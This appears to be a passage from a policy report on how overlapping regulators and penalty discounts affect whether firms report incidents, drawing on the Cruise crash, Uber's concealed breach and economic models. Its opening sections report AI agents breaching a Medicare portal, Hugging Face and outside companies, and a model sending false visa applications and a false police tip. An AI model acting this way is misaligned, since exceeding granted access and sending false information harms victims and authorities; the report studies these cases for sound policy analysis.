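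The clearest example of late notice is the Australian case, in which an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. The breach was in the news by 23 September. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation.

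The explanation is plausible, since engineers often need weeks to reconstruct what an agent did. But the government could have checked its own portal without a finished investigation, so a short first notice, followed by corrections, would have been enough. The choice of inbox is harder to explain. Australia may not have had an obvious address where a foreign developer could report a misbehaving agent, but a company of OpenAI's size could surely have found a better address than the one it used.

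### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic halted its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and reviewed 141,006 test runs. According to Faisal, the review found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner, which had left the models connected to the internet. It notified the partner and the affected organisations on 27 July, and the Commission official's remarks suggest that it told the Commission before it told the public. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review, in which case one firm's report helped to uncover another's failures.

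The visa applications and the false police tip became public in October, about five months after the earliest applications. Hoefer adds that the State Department processed none of the applications and that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the tip only a week or two after learning of it.

The State Department and the police, neither of which regulates AI, needed to hear about these events because a model had sent them false or unwanted information. No AI reporting law would clearly have directed Anthropic to notify either of them. Within days of the news, the White House demanded immediate disclosure.

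Less is known about Google's case. Its Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Google or the lab may have told the three companies, or an authority, much earlier, so the delay in telling the public does not show that reporting was also delayed. It is also unclear which of them should have reported the incident, because the lab ran the test and Google built the model.

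### The Cruise crash of 2023

None of the 2026 cases has yet led to a known penalty for poor reporting, but an older case led to several. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

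Cruise met regulators promptly, the next day, but the California Department of Motor Vehicles stated in its suspension order that the video Cruise showed it ended when the car first stopped. The department learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video at the first meeting. Its early written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, left out the dragging.

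Four authorities then acted separately:

| Authority | Date | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | October 2023 | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 penalty |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 fine, under an agreement that deferred prosecution |

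The three financial penalties total about $2.1 million, and all concerned what Cruise had failed to tell the authorities. In its agreement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The suspension, which was also based on the safety of the cars, probably cost Cruise far more than the fines because it stopped the company's driverless service in California.

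The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, did not find that the evidence established an intent to mislead. The firm reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with regulators on 3 October. Staff tried to play the full video, but internet problems interfered in some of the meetings, and nobody pointed out the dragging aloud. Executives were focused on correcting press reports that blamed Cruise's car for the original collision. Cruise paid for this account, and its later admission to the Justice Department is a reason to treat it with some caution.

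The crash also shows a benefit of overlapping jurisdiction. The Department of Motor Vehicles discovered the omission because it talked with another agency that had more complete information. With only one regulator, the omission might have gone unnoticed for longer.

### Where the time went

A late report can mean that the firm didn't know about the incident or that it knew and said nothing, and the cases differ a good deal on this.

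| Incident | From event to detection by the firm | From detection to first outside notice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 8 days from the first code on Hugging Face's servers | 1 to 2 days |
| OpenAI and RubyGems | Unclear | No formal EU report about four months after the event |
| OpenAI and Medicare | Unclear | About a month to the government |
| Anthropic's police tip | About two months | A week or two |
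| Google's Gemini | Unclear | Unclear; the public heard nearly two months after the event |
| Cruise | Hours | Less than a day, but incomplete |

A reporting deadline can shorten only the second delay. Even a 24-hour limit would have saved the Philadelphia police at most a week or two, because Anthropic had nothing to report for most of the time. Better monitoring would have helped them more. In the Medicare case, a deadline of a few days would have removed most of the month's delay, if it had covered the breach and OpenAI had complied.

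Reporting thresholds seem to have mattered at least as much as deadlines. GovAI observes that, although several jurisdictions already had mandatory reporting, the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI firms and the companies that rogue agents had breached. The best-documented break-in of the year did not have to be reported in California, and whether it had to be reported in the EU is still in dispute.

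### Why the firms may have kept quiet

These cases don't establish that firms held back because too many regulators could punish them. OpenAI attributes the Medicare delay to an unfinished investigation. For RubyGems, the company may have believed that no law required a report. Anthropic did not know about the police tip for two months. Firms may also keep quiet to avoid bad publicity or lawsuits, or to give a software maker time to fix a flaw before attackers hear of it. All of these reasons could apply even if a firm had only one regulator, and some could apply even if it had none.

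The Hugging Face case suggests the opposite. OpenAI informed the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the authority with the largest fines in this field, although it could argue that it owed no report. But it did so before 2 August, when the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models took effect. The RubyGems incident became public after that date, and OpenAI filed no formal report on it. Fear of a fine could explain the change, but RubyGems was also a much less serious incident, if OpenAI's account is correct, and that could explain it too.

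Better evidence would come from comparing similar incidents that differed mainly in how many authorities could impose a penalty. The 2026 cases also differ in almost everything else, including how much harm they did and how likely the victim was to notice. They include only incidents that became known, so any break-in that a firm kept hidden because it feared several regulators would be missing.

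## How can reporting rules give firms a reason to stay silent or stop looking?

Economic theory can help show when extra regulators would make firms report less, though the cases of 2026 cannot. Economists have modelled offenders who report themselves since the early 1990s, mostly in cases of pollution, fraud and price-fixing, and two of their findings matter for AI incidents. A firm that cares only about money will report an incident when it expects reporting to cost less than staying silent and risking discovery. If it has to pay for every incident it finds, it may also do better by not looking for them.

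### When reporting is cheaper than silence

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) considered an authority that checks only some of the people who might have done harm. Suppose it catches 30% of offenders and fines each of them $20 million, so that an offence costs $6 million on average. If the authority lets anyone who confesses pay $6 million instead, offenders lose nothing on average by confessing, and offending is no more attractive because its expected cost is unchanged. The authority saves the cost of investigating people who confess, and they no longer risk the $20 million fine. The discount has to be large for this to work, and in this example it is 70% of the full penalty.

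A slightly fuller version is useful for a firm that has found an AI incident of its own. With one regulator, the firm reports if

rF + c ≤ p(F + S)

F is the ordinary penalty for the incident, r is the share of F that a firm pays if it reports, and c is the cost of preparing the report and going through an investigation. p is the chance that the regulator discovers an unreported incident, and S is the surcharge for concealment. Kaplow and Shavell's basic model leaves out c and treats F + S as a single sum.

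The amounts in these examples are invented. If F and S are $10 million each, p is 0.3, r is 0.5 and c is $0.5 million, reporting costs $5.5 million and silence costs $6 million, so the firm reports. It would stay silent if it put the chance of discovery below 27.5%, if reporters had to pay more than 55% of the penalty, or if it was less than 90% sure of getting the discount.

The need for near-certainty is awkward for regulators, who often prefer to decide case by case. Luz and Spagnolo (2017), in *Leniency, Collusion, Corruption, and Whistleblowing*, note that the first American leniency programme for price-fixers drew about one application a year, most likely because prosecutors had so much discretion over who would benefit. Applications rose sharply after a 1993 reform that, among other things, made immunity automatic for the first firm to report before an investigation began.

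It is much harder to get firms to report incidents that nobody outside can see. If an agent gets around its limits during training but affects nothing outside the firm, the incident might have a 5% chance of being discovered. Silence would then cost the firm $1 million on average. If the firm still had to pay half the penalty after reporting, it would report only if the surcharge for concealment were $100 million instead of $10 million. Kaplow and Shavell give three plausible reasons why people don't confess: the odds of discovery are low, the discount for confessing is too small, or they don't know the risk or don't realize they have done anything reportable.

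Low maximum fines have a similar effect. At California's maximum of $1 million per violation, with a 30% chance of discovery, hiding one violation costs a firm $0.3 million on average, less than the $0.5 million cost of reporting. The firm would therefore stay silent even if reporters paid no penalty. If developers do report to California, they probably do so for reasons other than the fine.

### Adding two more regulators

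Now suppose two more regulators receive the report. Each can impose the same penalty and surcharge, and dealing with each costs another $0.5 million. The result depends on whether the new regulators also give a discount to firms that report, and on how the three find out about hidden incidents.

| Situation | Cost of reporting ($m) | Cost of silence ($m) | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regulator, which gives a 50% discount | 5.5 | 6 | Reports |
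| Three regulators, only one of which gives the discount | 26.5 | 18 | Stays silent |
| Three regulators, all of which give the discount | 16.5 | 18 | Reports |
| Three regulators, only one of which gives the discount, but each may discover the incident independently and tell the others | 26.5 | 39.4 | Reports |

When only the original regulator gives a discount, a firm that reports pays $5 million to that regulator, $10 million to each of the other two and $1.5 million in reporting costs, for a total of $26.5 million. A firm that stays silent has a 30% chance of paying three penalties and three surcharges, which total $60 million, so its expected cost is $18 million. Most of the incentive to stay silent comes from the two missing discounts, which cost the firm $10 million. Replacing all three reporting forms with one would save it only $1 million.

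If all three regulators give the discount, both sides of the comparison triple, so the firm makes the same choice as it would with one regulator. Overlapping jurisdiction doesn't discourage reporting in this case.

Overlap among regulators can even encourage reporting. If each of the three regulators has an independent 30% chance of discovering the incident, the chance that all three miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. There is then a 66% chance that at least one discovers it and tells the others, leaving the firm with the full $60 million bill. Silence now has an expected cost of $39.4 million, while reporting without any discount would cost $31.5 million, so the firm would report.

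Real authorities probably fall between these extremes. They read the same newspapers and may hear from the same victim, so their chances of discovering an incident aren't independent, but agencies do talk to each other, as they did in the Cruise case. Without two of the three discounts, the firm in this example would report once the combined chance of discovery passed about 44%.

### Telling only the friendliest authority

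The firm could also report only to the regulator that gives the discount. If the regulators don't share information, this costs $5.5 million plus a 30% risk of paying $20 million to each of the other two, for an expected total of $17.5 million. That is slightly less than the cost of telling nobody ($18 million) and much less than the cost of telling all three ($26.5 million). But if a rule meant to inform all three regulators requires that regulator to pass the report on, reporting to it costs as much as telling all three, so the firm tells nobody.

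Choi and Gerlach (2010), in *Global Cartels, Leniency Programs and International Antitrust Cooperation*, found something similar in a more careful model. Two firms fix prices in two countries, and the authority in each country offers immunity to the first firm that confesses. If the authorities share nothing, the firms may confess in only one country and risk prosecution in the other. Sharing leads and evidence from investigations makes confession more common, but sharing the confessions themselves can make it more or less common. With such sharing, firms that would have confessed in one country confess in both if prosecution is fairly likely to succeed and fines are large relative to profits, but in neither if prosecution is less likely to succeed and fines are small.

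Price-fixing is an imperfect comparison. A cartel member worries that its partner will confess first, but an AI developer usually has no partner in the offence. A testing company or a victim may still report the problem before the developer does. The model shows that sharing reports can backfire, but it shows little about how often that would happen. Competition agencies still take the risk seriously. The International Competition Network's *Guidance on Enhancing Cross-Border* (2020) aims in part to reduce the disincentives for firms that might seek leniency in several jurisdictions.

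The same thing can happen inside one country. Luz and Spagnolo studied companies that rig bids for government contracts and bribe officials in the process. A firm that confesses to the rigging may get immunity from the competition authority, but its confession also exposes it to prosecution for bribery. Luz and Spagnolo suggest a "one-stop point" where a firm could report both crimes and receive leniency for both. A shared reporting channel would not be enough without the leniency. In the example above, the firm would still stay silent if the channel sent its report to three regulators and two of them imposed full penalties.

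### Why a firm might stop looking

Before a firm knows about an incident, it has to decide how hard to look. Arlen (1994) examined this decision in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, and Arlen and Kraakman (1997) restate the argument in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*. If the law makes a firm pay for everything its employees do wrong, monitoring them affects its expected liability in two ways. Monitoring lowers liability by deterring some misconduct, but raises it by making the government more likely to learn about the rest, because investigators can demand the firm's records. Investigators of the securities firm Princeton Newport, for example, used its trading records and then tapes of its traders' telephone calls.

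In an example from Arlen and Kraakman, five employees break the law if the firm doesn't monitor them, and the government has a one in five chance of catching each, so the firm can expect to pay one fine. If the firm does monitor them, only three break the law, but the chance of catching each rises to one in two, so the firm can expect to pay one and a half fines. Monitoring prevents two offences but leaves the firm worse off, even before counting the cost of monitoring, and a larger fine increases the firm's loss.

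Employees behave better under monitoring because they fear dismissal or prosecution. It's not clear that AI agents do too, so monitoring probably benefits an AI firm more by catching trouble early than by deterring it. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an incident this year, monitoring costs $0.2 million, early detection would save the firm $5 million in damage to its business, and three regulators all give the 50% discount. If the firm doesn't monitor, it won't know about the incident, so the regulators cannot add a surcharge for concealing it.

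With monitoring, the firm pays $0.2 million and has a 20% chance of filing a report that costs it $16.5 million, for an expected cost of $3.5 million. Without monitoring, it has a 20% chance of losing the $5 million and facing a 30% risk of three ordinary penalties, for an expected cost of $2.8 million. The firm would report any incident it found, but it doesn't monitor because finding one would make the $16.5 million cost certain.

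| Rules | Cost of monitoring ($m) | Cost of not monitoring ($m) | Does the firm monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regulator; reporters pay 50% | 1.3 | 1.6 | Yes |
| Three regulators; reporters pay 50% | 3.5 | 2.8 | No |
| Three regulators; reporters pay 35% | 2.6 | 2.8 | Yes |
| Three regulators; reporters pay 50%; each adds $5 million for poor monitoring | 3.5 | 3.7 | Yes |
| Three regulators; penalties double; reporters pay 25% | 3.5 | 4.6 | Yes |

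With a single regulator, the firm would have monitored. Overlap removes its reason to monitor even though every regulator gives the discount, because the penalties triple while the $5 million benefit of early detection stays the same. A discount large enough to make a firm report a known incident may still be too small to make it monitor. With three regulators, the firm will report a known incident if reporters pay up to 55% of the penalty, but it will monitor only if they pay about 38% or less.

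Harsher penalties for concealment can give firms more reason to stop looking for incidents. In the earlier case, where only one of the three regulators gives a discount, doubling the surcharge to $20 million raises the cost of silence to $27 million. That is slightly more than the $26.5 million cost of reporting, so the firm starts to report the incidents it knows about. But monitoring now costs it $5.5 million a year, up from $3.8 million, while not monitoring still costs $2.8 million. A legislature that looked only at whether firms report known incidents would miss this effect.

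Arlen and Kraakman would make the penalty depend on whether the firm policed itself properly. If a firm that monitors properly escapes liability, discovering an incident cannot hurt it. But they don't recommend removing liability entirely, because a firm that pays nothing for the harm it causes has too little reason to avoid risky business. They think the most widely useful design sets a high penalty and reduces it for firms that monitor, investigate and report, but still leaves them a substantial sum to pay. The last row of the table is a rough version of this design. Firms that report still pay each regulator $5 million, as they did at the start, but ignorance has become much more expensive. Doubling the penalty and leaving the discount at 50% would instead have raised the cost of monitoring to $6.5 million, compared with $4.6 million for ignorance.

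A duty to monitor works only if a regulator or court can tell good monitoring from bad. Arlen and Kraakman expect this to be especially difficult where an industry has no standard monitoring technology, as seems true of frontier AI. They think even a badly specified duty would induce some monitoring, whereas strict liability may induce none. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a related approach, safe harbours, which offer reduced penalties or immunity to firms that find violations through systematic auditing, disclose them promptly and fix them, with exceptions for serious or bad-faith cases.

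### Waiting, blurring and over-reporting

A firm that intends to report may still gain by waiting. If the 50% discount remains available after an investigation opens, the firm in the first example can wait to confess until a regulator investigates. It then pays $5.5 million in 30% of cases and nothing in the rest, or $1.65 million on average. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that the discount should be large when the authorities have little evidence and small once they have a lot. A confession is particularly valuable when investigators know about the harm but not who caused it, because it ends the search. A report from OpenAI would have saved the most work while Hugging Face's intruder was unidentified.

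Firms can also put off the formal finding that triggers some reporting deadlines until they are certain of the facts. Some of this delay is innocent, because early facts are often wrong and a firm may not want to mislead anyone. But a regulator that punishes honest mistakes in early reports gives firms a reason to wait. The regulator may also find it hard to tell an honest mistake from an omission like Cruise's.

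If the regulator rewards the mere act of reporting, a firm can get the reduced penalty with a vague report. It might mention "unexpected network activity" but omit that an engineer had noticed the same activity in May, and the worst facts would still be unlikely to come out. Arlen (2022) argues that enforcement policy must get companies to detect and report misconduct, and also to provide evidence of its full scope and who was responsible. Insurance may discourage firms from providing that evidence. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), insurers and policyholders trying to limit liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and firms then hide forensic findings that could be evidence of negligence. There is evidence of this in cyber insurance, and the paper predicts the same for AI.

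A firm can also disclose minor violations to protect itself over more serious ones. *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders* (Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall, 2015) shows that companies fixing prices for several products may have a reason to form "sacrificial cartels" in the less valuable products and confess to those, which makes convictions over the more valuable products less likely. An AI developer might similarly report several minor incidents to build a record of cooperation while withholding a serious one. This is speculation, but a regulator that judged firms by the number of their reports would give them a reason to do this.

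Large penalties and unclear thresholds can produce too many reports. Suppose a trivial event costs $10,000 to report, and there is a 1% chance a regulator would later decide it was reportable. If an unreported violation has a 30% chance of being discovered and would then cost the firm $20 million, staying silent has an expected cost of $60,000, so the firm sensibly reports. But agency staff must read these reports, and a hundred of them can hide one that matters.

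Kaplow and Shavell include the cost of processing reports in their model. If the authority would have discovered 30% of offenders anyway, self-reporting saves it money only when an investigation costs more than about 2.3 times as much as processing a report. They conclude that the authority may do better not to ask for reports of acts whose harm is below some level. This argument supports a reporting threshold, but the threshold it implies is probably too high for AI. In their model, the main benefit of a report is the investigation it saves, whereas a report of a near miss may be worth reading because it helps other firms avoid the same failure.

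### Leniency that weakens prevention

The 35% rate in the monitoring table also has a drawback, because it reduces the firm's incentive to prevent incidents. Suppose the firm can buy a safeguard that halves the chance of an incident, from 20% to 10%. When reporters pay 50% and the firm doesn't monitor, an incident costs it $14 million on average, so the safeguard is worth $1.4 million. When reporters pay 35% and the firm does monitor, an incident costs it $12 million on average, so the safeguard is worth $1.2 million. If the safeguard costs $1.3 million, lowering the rate from 50% to 35% leads the firm to start monitoring but stop buying the safeguard.

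Knowing about more incidents might be worth having slightly more of them if the safeguard prevents leaks of customer data, but it would not be if the safeguard prevents a catastrophe. Doubling the penalty and charging firms that report 25% avoids this tradeoff in the example, because the firm then monitors and an incident costs it $16.5 million. That may not be possible where a statute caps the fine.

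The worry has a long history outside AI. Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, complains that settlements and generous credit for failed compliance plans have left American corporate enforcement with "more carrots than sticks". Choi and Gerlach cite earlier work by Motta and Polo in which leniency makes cartels cheaper to prosecute but may also encourage firms to form them, because the firms expect to pay less if an investigation begins.

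### What the arithmetic leaves out

A firm may fear news of an incident more than the fine. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) cites studies in which companies lost market value after announcing a security breach, and adds that they may also lose the confidence of customers and partners. But Coffee thinks that even record corporate fines seldom affect the share price. If both are right, a discount on the fine may do less to encourage listed companies to report than the model predicts, and letting them report confidentially may do more than the discount.

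Lawsuits also discourage reporting, because a regulator's discount doesn't reduce what plaintiffs can claim. Suppose that a report to the regulator becomes public and that customers will sue for $2 million once they learn of the incident. With a single regulator, reporting then costs the firm $7.5 million and silence costs $6.6 million, so a fairly small lawsuit is enough to keep the firm quiet. Luz and Spagnolo point to research on cartels suggesting that badly drafted law causes this conflict between discounts and lawsuits, and that better rules on damages could remove it. It would be useful to know whether the same holds for AI harm, where the victims and the amounts are much less predictable.

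Hundreds of a firm's employees may also know about an incident, and any of them could tell a regulator or a journalist out of conscience. This makes discovery much more likely than if the authorities worked alone. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, count whistleblower protection among the main ways to make AI companies more transparent. It's less obvious how to treat the employer after an employee reports. Angelucci and Han, who study corporate crime, observe that schemes for employees to report are rare and have no systematic approach to the company's penalty. If a firm lost its penalty discount because an engineer reported an incident, managers would have a reason to hide incidents from engineers.

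A large AI developer will also deal with the same regulators for years. It may report an incident even when doing so hurts it in the short term, because it wants regulators to believe it later. This could explain some of the reports that developers have made without a clear duty. But the same long relationship can discourage reporting if a candid report brings closer scrutiny of everything the firm does next, or if other developers see a candid firm penalized heavily.

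The largest gap is that nobody knows the chance of discovery for AI incidents, and every result above depends on it. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) warns that the public record of AI misbehaviour includes only what somebody noticed and disclosed. Cartel researchers have the same problem. Luz and Spagnolo note that convictions could rise after a leniency programme begins because the programme works or because there are more cartels to convict.

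## Do duplicate reports and investigations discourage disclosure in practice?

Critics of overlapping regulation often treat three claims as one: that duplicate reports waste money, that they make reporting later or less detailed, and that they lead firms to hide incidents. Any of these could be true without the others. A bank could spend heavily on redundant forms and still report every breach on time. In the arithmetic above, missing discounts mattered far more to the firm than extra forms, so showing that paperwork is expensive would not show that it causes concealment. AI reporting duties are too new to test any of the claims properly, so the evidence comes from computer breaches and pollution.

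### What duplication costs

In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) counted 45 active federal requirements to report cyber incidents, spread over 22 agencies, and expected seven more, according to IT Brew's *Cyber incident reporting requirements are way too complex, federal report finds* (2023). In July 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found 48 regulations that require incident reports to a total of 27 agencies (*Cybersecurity Regulations*, 2026). GAO searched federal regulations by keyword and may have counted differently from DHS, so the figures don't show whether the total grew, but they suggest that it hadn't fallen much despite three years of official concern.

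No firm is subject to all 48 rules, so the total does not show how many reports a firm must file. Fifteen of the rules apply in financial services and come from eight agencies, but a given bank or broker will face only some. GAO calls the requirements "potentially" duplicative, and it did not measure how many reports a firm files after an incident or what they cost. The overlap can also be smaller than the number of rules suggests. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), a consultancy's commentary, points out that only two of the 19 regulations that GAO assigns to the energy sector require incident reports, and that electricity companies can already use one form for both. Energy companies also face duties under rules written for other sectors, such as pipelines, or for all listed companies.

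The main evidence of the burden on firms comes from firms themselves. GAO held a three-hour discussion with seven industry representatives in September 2025 and published a summary of their views in March 2026. At least five called cost a significant factor in dealing with cybersecurity regulations. Three or four said that time spent on potentially duplicative requirements leaves less time for responding to incidents. One said that its sector already had to report within an hour, and that a proposed CISA rule would add another report within 72 hours.

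Another panel in July 2026 had six participants from energy, finance and health care. According to Ampyx Cyber, some of the financial participants described reporting one incident to the credit union regulator within 72 hours, to CISA within 24 to 72 hours under the proposed rule, and to investors within four business days. Each of these requirements has its own definition of a reportable incident.

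There are good reasons to discount this testimony. The participants represented regulated firms, which would benefit from lighter rules whether or not the current ones are wasteful. GAO recruited them from organisations that had already submitted comments on cyber reporting or harmonisation, so they probably held stronger views than average. At least one trade body, the Electric Power Supply Association, sat on both panels, so the second panel was not fully independent of the first. The complaint about cost also covered cybersecurity regulation in general, including audits and security plans, so it is hard to tell how much of it concerned duplicate incident reports.

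Even so, a second form clearly takes extra time to complete, though there is no reliable estimate of how much. Several of GAO's participants thought the burden falls hardest on small organisations, which may have no compliance staff. If they're right, duplication would matter less to a frontier AI developer with a large legal department than to a clinic that uses the developer's model.

### Whether reports become later or thinner

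There is better evidence that reports lack detail than that they arrive late. This evidence concerns legal privilege, which protects certain communications with lawyers, and material prepared for a lawsuit, from disclosure to courts and opponents. A firm can lose this protection by showing the material to an outsider, so a forensic report it gives to one regulator may end up with the customers who are suing it.

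*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines how this fear affects investigations of cyber breaches, using 69 interviews conducted between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to list "all the screw ups".

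When investigators did write a report, lawyers usually shaped it. A former investigator recalled two or three days of argument over whether to state that a particular server was vulnerable. Several lawyers said they were unlikely to ask for a report if the client's security had been extremely poor or its response negligent. Other firms could probably learn the most from these cases.

It is less clear that the number of regulators causes any of this. The lawyers mostly worried about private lawsuits. One said that about three-quarters of cases used to produce a written report, but that at least three-quarters no longer did after a 2020 court ruling against Capital One, a bank that had tried to keep its breach report privileged. No new regulator had arrived in that time, but the ruling had made lawyers less confident that they could keep such reports from plaintiffs.

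Some of the interviews do address overlap, though. A regulator complained that agencies find it harder to collect information because many lawyers believe "once you share with one branch of government, you share with all of them". The FBI official quoted earlier thought that companies misunderstood what his bureau passes on, but the fear is not always mistaken. A lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that some agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), often ask a firm for anything it has given to another government body. Lawyers who expect that request have a reason to tell the FBI less, even if the FBI shares nothing.

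Another lawyer described writing a separate document to satisfy the GDPR or HIPAA while withholding the privileged report. Reporting to another regulator in this way may produce another document without disclosing any more facts.

Regulators can also lead firms to document more. Some lawyers said they might commission a full report for a client under heavy regulatory scrutiny, to show that it had responded properly. One always complied with requests from the SEC, because the client would have to deal with the agency again and a damaged relationship would harm it more than losing privilege. An extra regulator could therefore lead a firm to record and disclose either more or less, depending on what the firm expects to gain from that regulator's goodwill.

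As Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge, these interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it. The researchers found many of their subjects through insurers' lists of approved law firms and recommendations from other interviewees. They didn't interview companies' general counsels, who might have described the decisions differently. A companion paper, *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), also rests on 69 interviews and includes all three researchers among its authors, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

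The evidence on delay is weaker. Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about privilege slows investigations, but did not measure by how much. One of GAO's participants said it was hard to collect information for several bodies in a short time. Neither source compares reporting dates between firms that answer to one authority and firms that answer to several.

Duplicate reporting could either speed up or delay disclosure. A firm with deadlines of one hour, 72 hours and four business days has to establish the basic facts within the first hour, so it may file its later reports sooner. But a firm that must give the same account to five authorities may delay any report it can, because it would have to correct any mistake five times.

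### Whether firms conceal incidents

Uber's 2016 breach is probably the best-known case of a firm hiding a cyber incident from regulators. In November of that year, hackers told the company that they had taken its data. They had copied details of about 57 million riders and drivers, including some 600,000 American driver's licence numbers. The FTC was already investigating Uber over a smaller 2014 breach, and the company's chief security officer, Joseph Sullivan, had testified to the agency under oath ten days before the hackers made contact.

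Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward people who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Neither the FTC nor the drivers heard about the breach until November 2017, when Uber's new management disclosed it.

All 50 states and the District of Columbia then settled with Uber for $148 million. The British, Dutch and French data protection authorities fined it a total of roughly €1.4 million. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony, and he received three years' probation.

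Dozens of authorities could have acted on an honest report, which fits the theory that overlap encourages concealment. But the prosecution's case was mainly about one of them, the FTC. The new breach closely resembled the one the FTC was investigating, and news of it would have undermined both Uber's position and Sullivan's recent testimony. Uber might well have hidden the breach even if the FTC had been its only regulator. The case shows that a firm under investigation can have a strong motive to conceal, but it doesn't show whether the other authorities added to that motive.

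Research on pollution has larger samples. Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has waived or reduced penalties under its Audit Policy for firms that find, disclose and correct their own violations. This relief applies to the part of a fine based on how serious the violation was, but generally not to the part that recovers the money the firm saved by breaking the rule.

Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, assembled comprehensive data on the policy to study what made facilities use it. Facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if they had recently been through one of several kinds of enforcement action, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Both results agree with the economic theory.

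By contrast, *Corporate self-policing and the environment*, a 2006 study of the same policy, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement made companies more likely to disclose. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies whose violations came to light without the policy. Large companies used the policy more than small ones, and they tended to use it for failures to file the right paperwork rather than for more serious violations of emission limits or permits. That fits the earlier worry that firms may report minor matters and withhold serious ones.

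The studies' results may differ because of how they chose their comparisons. All 551 companies in the control group had been caught breaking a rule. If inspectors caught many of them, the group had more contact with inspectors than the average polluter, which could hide a real effect of inspections on disclosure. Short and Toffel's result could instead overstate the effect, because inspectors may concentrate on facilities that break more rules, and those facilities also have more to disclose. Neither study is conclusive, but neither found that scrutiny reduces disclosure.

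Both studies measured how actively authorities enforced the law, not how many authorities there were. A second visit from the same inspector doesn't expose a firm to a second penalty scheme, as a second regulator may. The immunity result is the most relevant to overlapping regulators because it suggests that a firm's decision to report depends on what it expects to happen afterward.

Breach-notification statistics can't settle whether duplicate reports and investigations discourage disclosure. In the first year of the GDPR, which also greatly raised the maximum fine, Britain's data protection authority received about 14,000 breach reports, up from about 3,300 the year before. Heavier penalties evidently did not stop firms as a whole from reporting. But the GDPR also made reporting mandatory for most organisations, where it had been voluntary, so the figures can't separate the effect of the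 fines from the effect of the duty. Comparisons between countries are also hard to interpret, because notification rates under the GDPR differ widely among member states, and a low rate might reflect concealment, fewer breaches, or a local habit of not reporting trivial ones.

Identity-theft complaints fell in American states that made firms report breaches to the attorney general. This evidence comes closer to testing whether duplicate reporting discourages disclosure, because those states added an authority that could sue. If the extra authority had led many firms to conceal breaches, fewer customers would have known to protect themselves, and complaints might have risen. The fall is weak evidence against a large effect, because the researchers measured complaints rather than disclosure.

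### What a second authority can catch

Overlap can also help regulators find gaps in what they have been told, a benefit that a study of paperwork would miss. In the Cruise case, one agency learned from another that the company's account had left out the worst part of the crash. In the electricity industry, U.S. utilities report disturbances to the Department of Energy and cyber incidents under a standard of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability rules. Ampyx Cyber notes that utilities had told the department about incidents that never reached NERC, and that this gap was part of the record behind a 2018 federal order to widen reporting.

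The two bodies asked different questions and set different thresholds, so an event could be reportable to one and not the other, and the utilities weren't necessarily hiding anything from NERC. But the example shows that a second channel can reveal events that a single, overly narrow definition misses. With only NERC's figures, officials would have had less reason to think that anything was missing. A narrow definition could also miss AI incidents, because whether a break-in is reportable can depend heavily on whether it injures anyone.

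A second authority may also have powers that the first lacks. The FTC had been investigating Uber longer than anyone else, but it imposed no fine for the hidden breach and settled for a stricter order on the company's future conduct. The states obtained the $148 million. If federal law had allowed only the FTC to receive breach reports and act on them, Uber's concealment would have cost it much less.

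Firms also treat authorities differently. Schwarcz and colleagues found that many lawyers thought it not worth complying with the FTC's requests, because they believed the agency either lacked the staff to bring a case or would punish the firm however much it cooperated. By contrast, a state insurance regulator could usually get the facts from the insurers it supervised, because it could threaten their licences. A country that relied on one authority would therefore do better with one like the insurance regulator than with one like the FTC.

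Not all the firms that complain about overlap want a single authority instead. When one of GAO's participants in September 2025 suggested a single body with the power to keep rules consistent, several others objected that it might impose the same approach on every sector and lack specialist knowledge. They also had an interest in keeping specialist regulators, which may be easier for their industries to influence.

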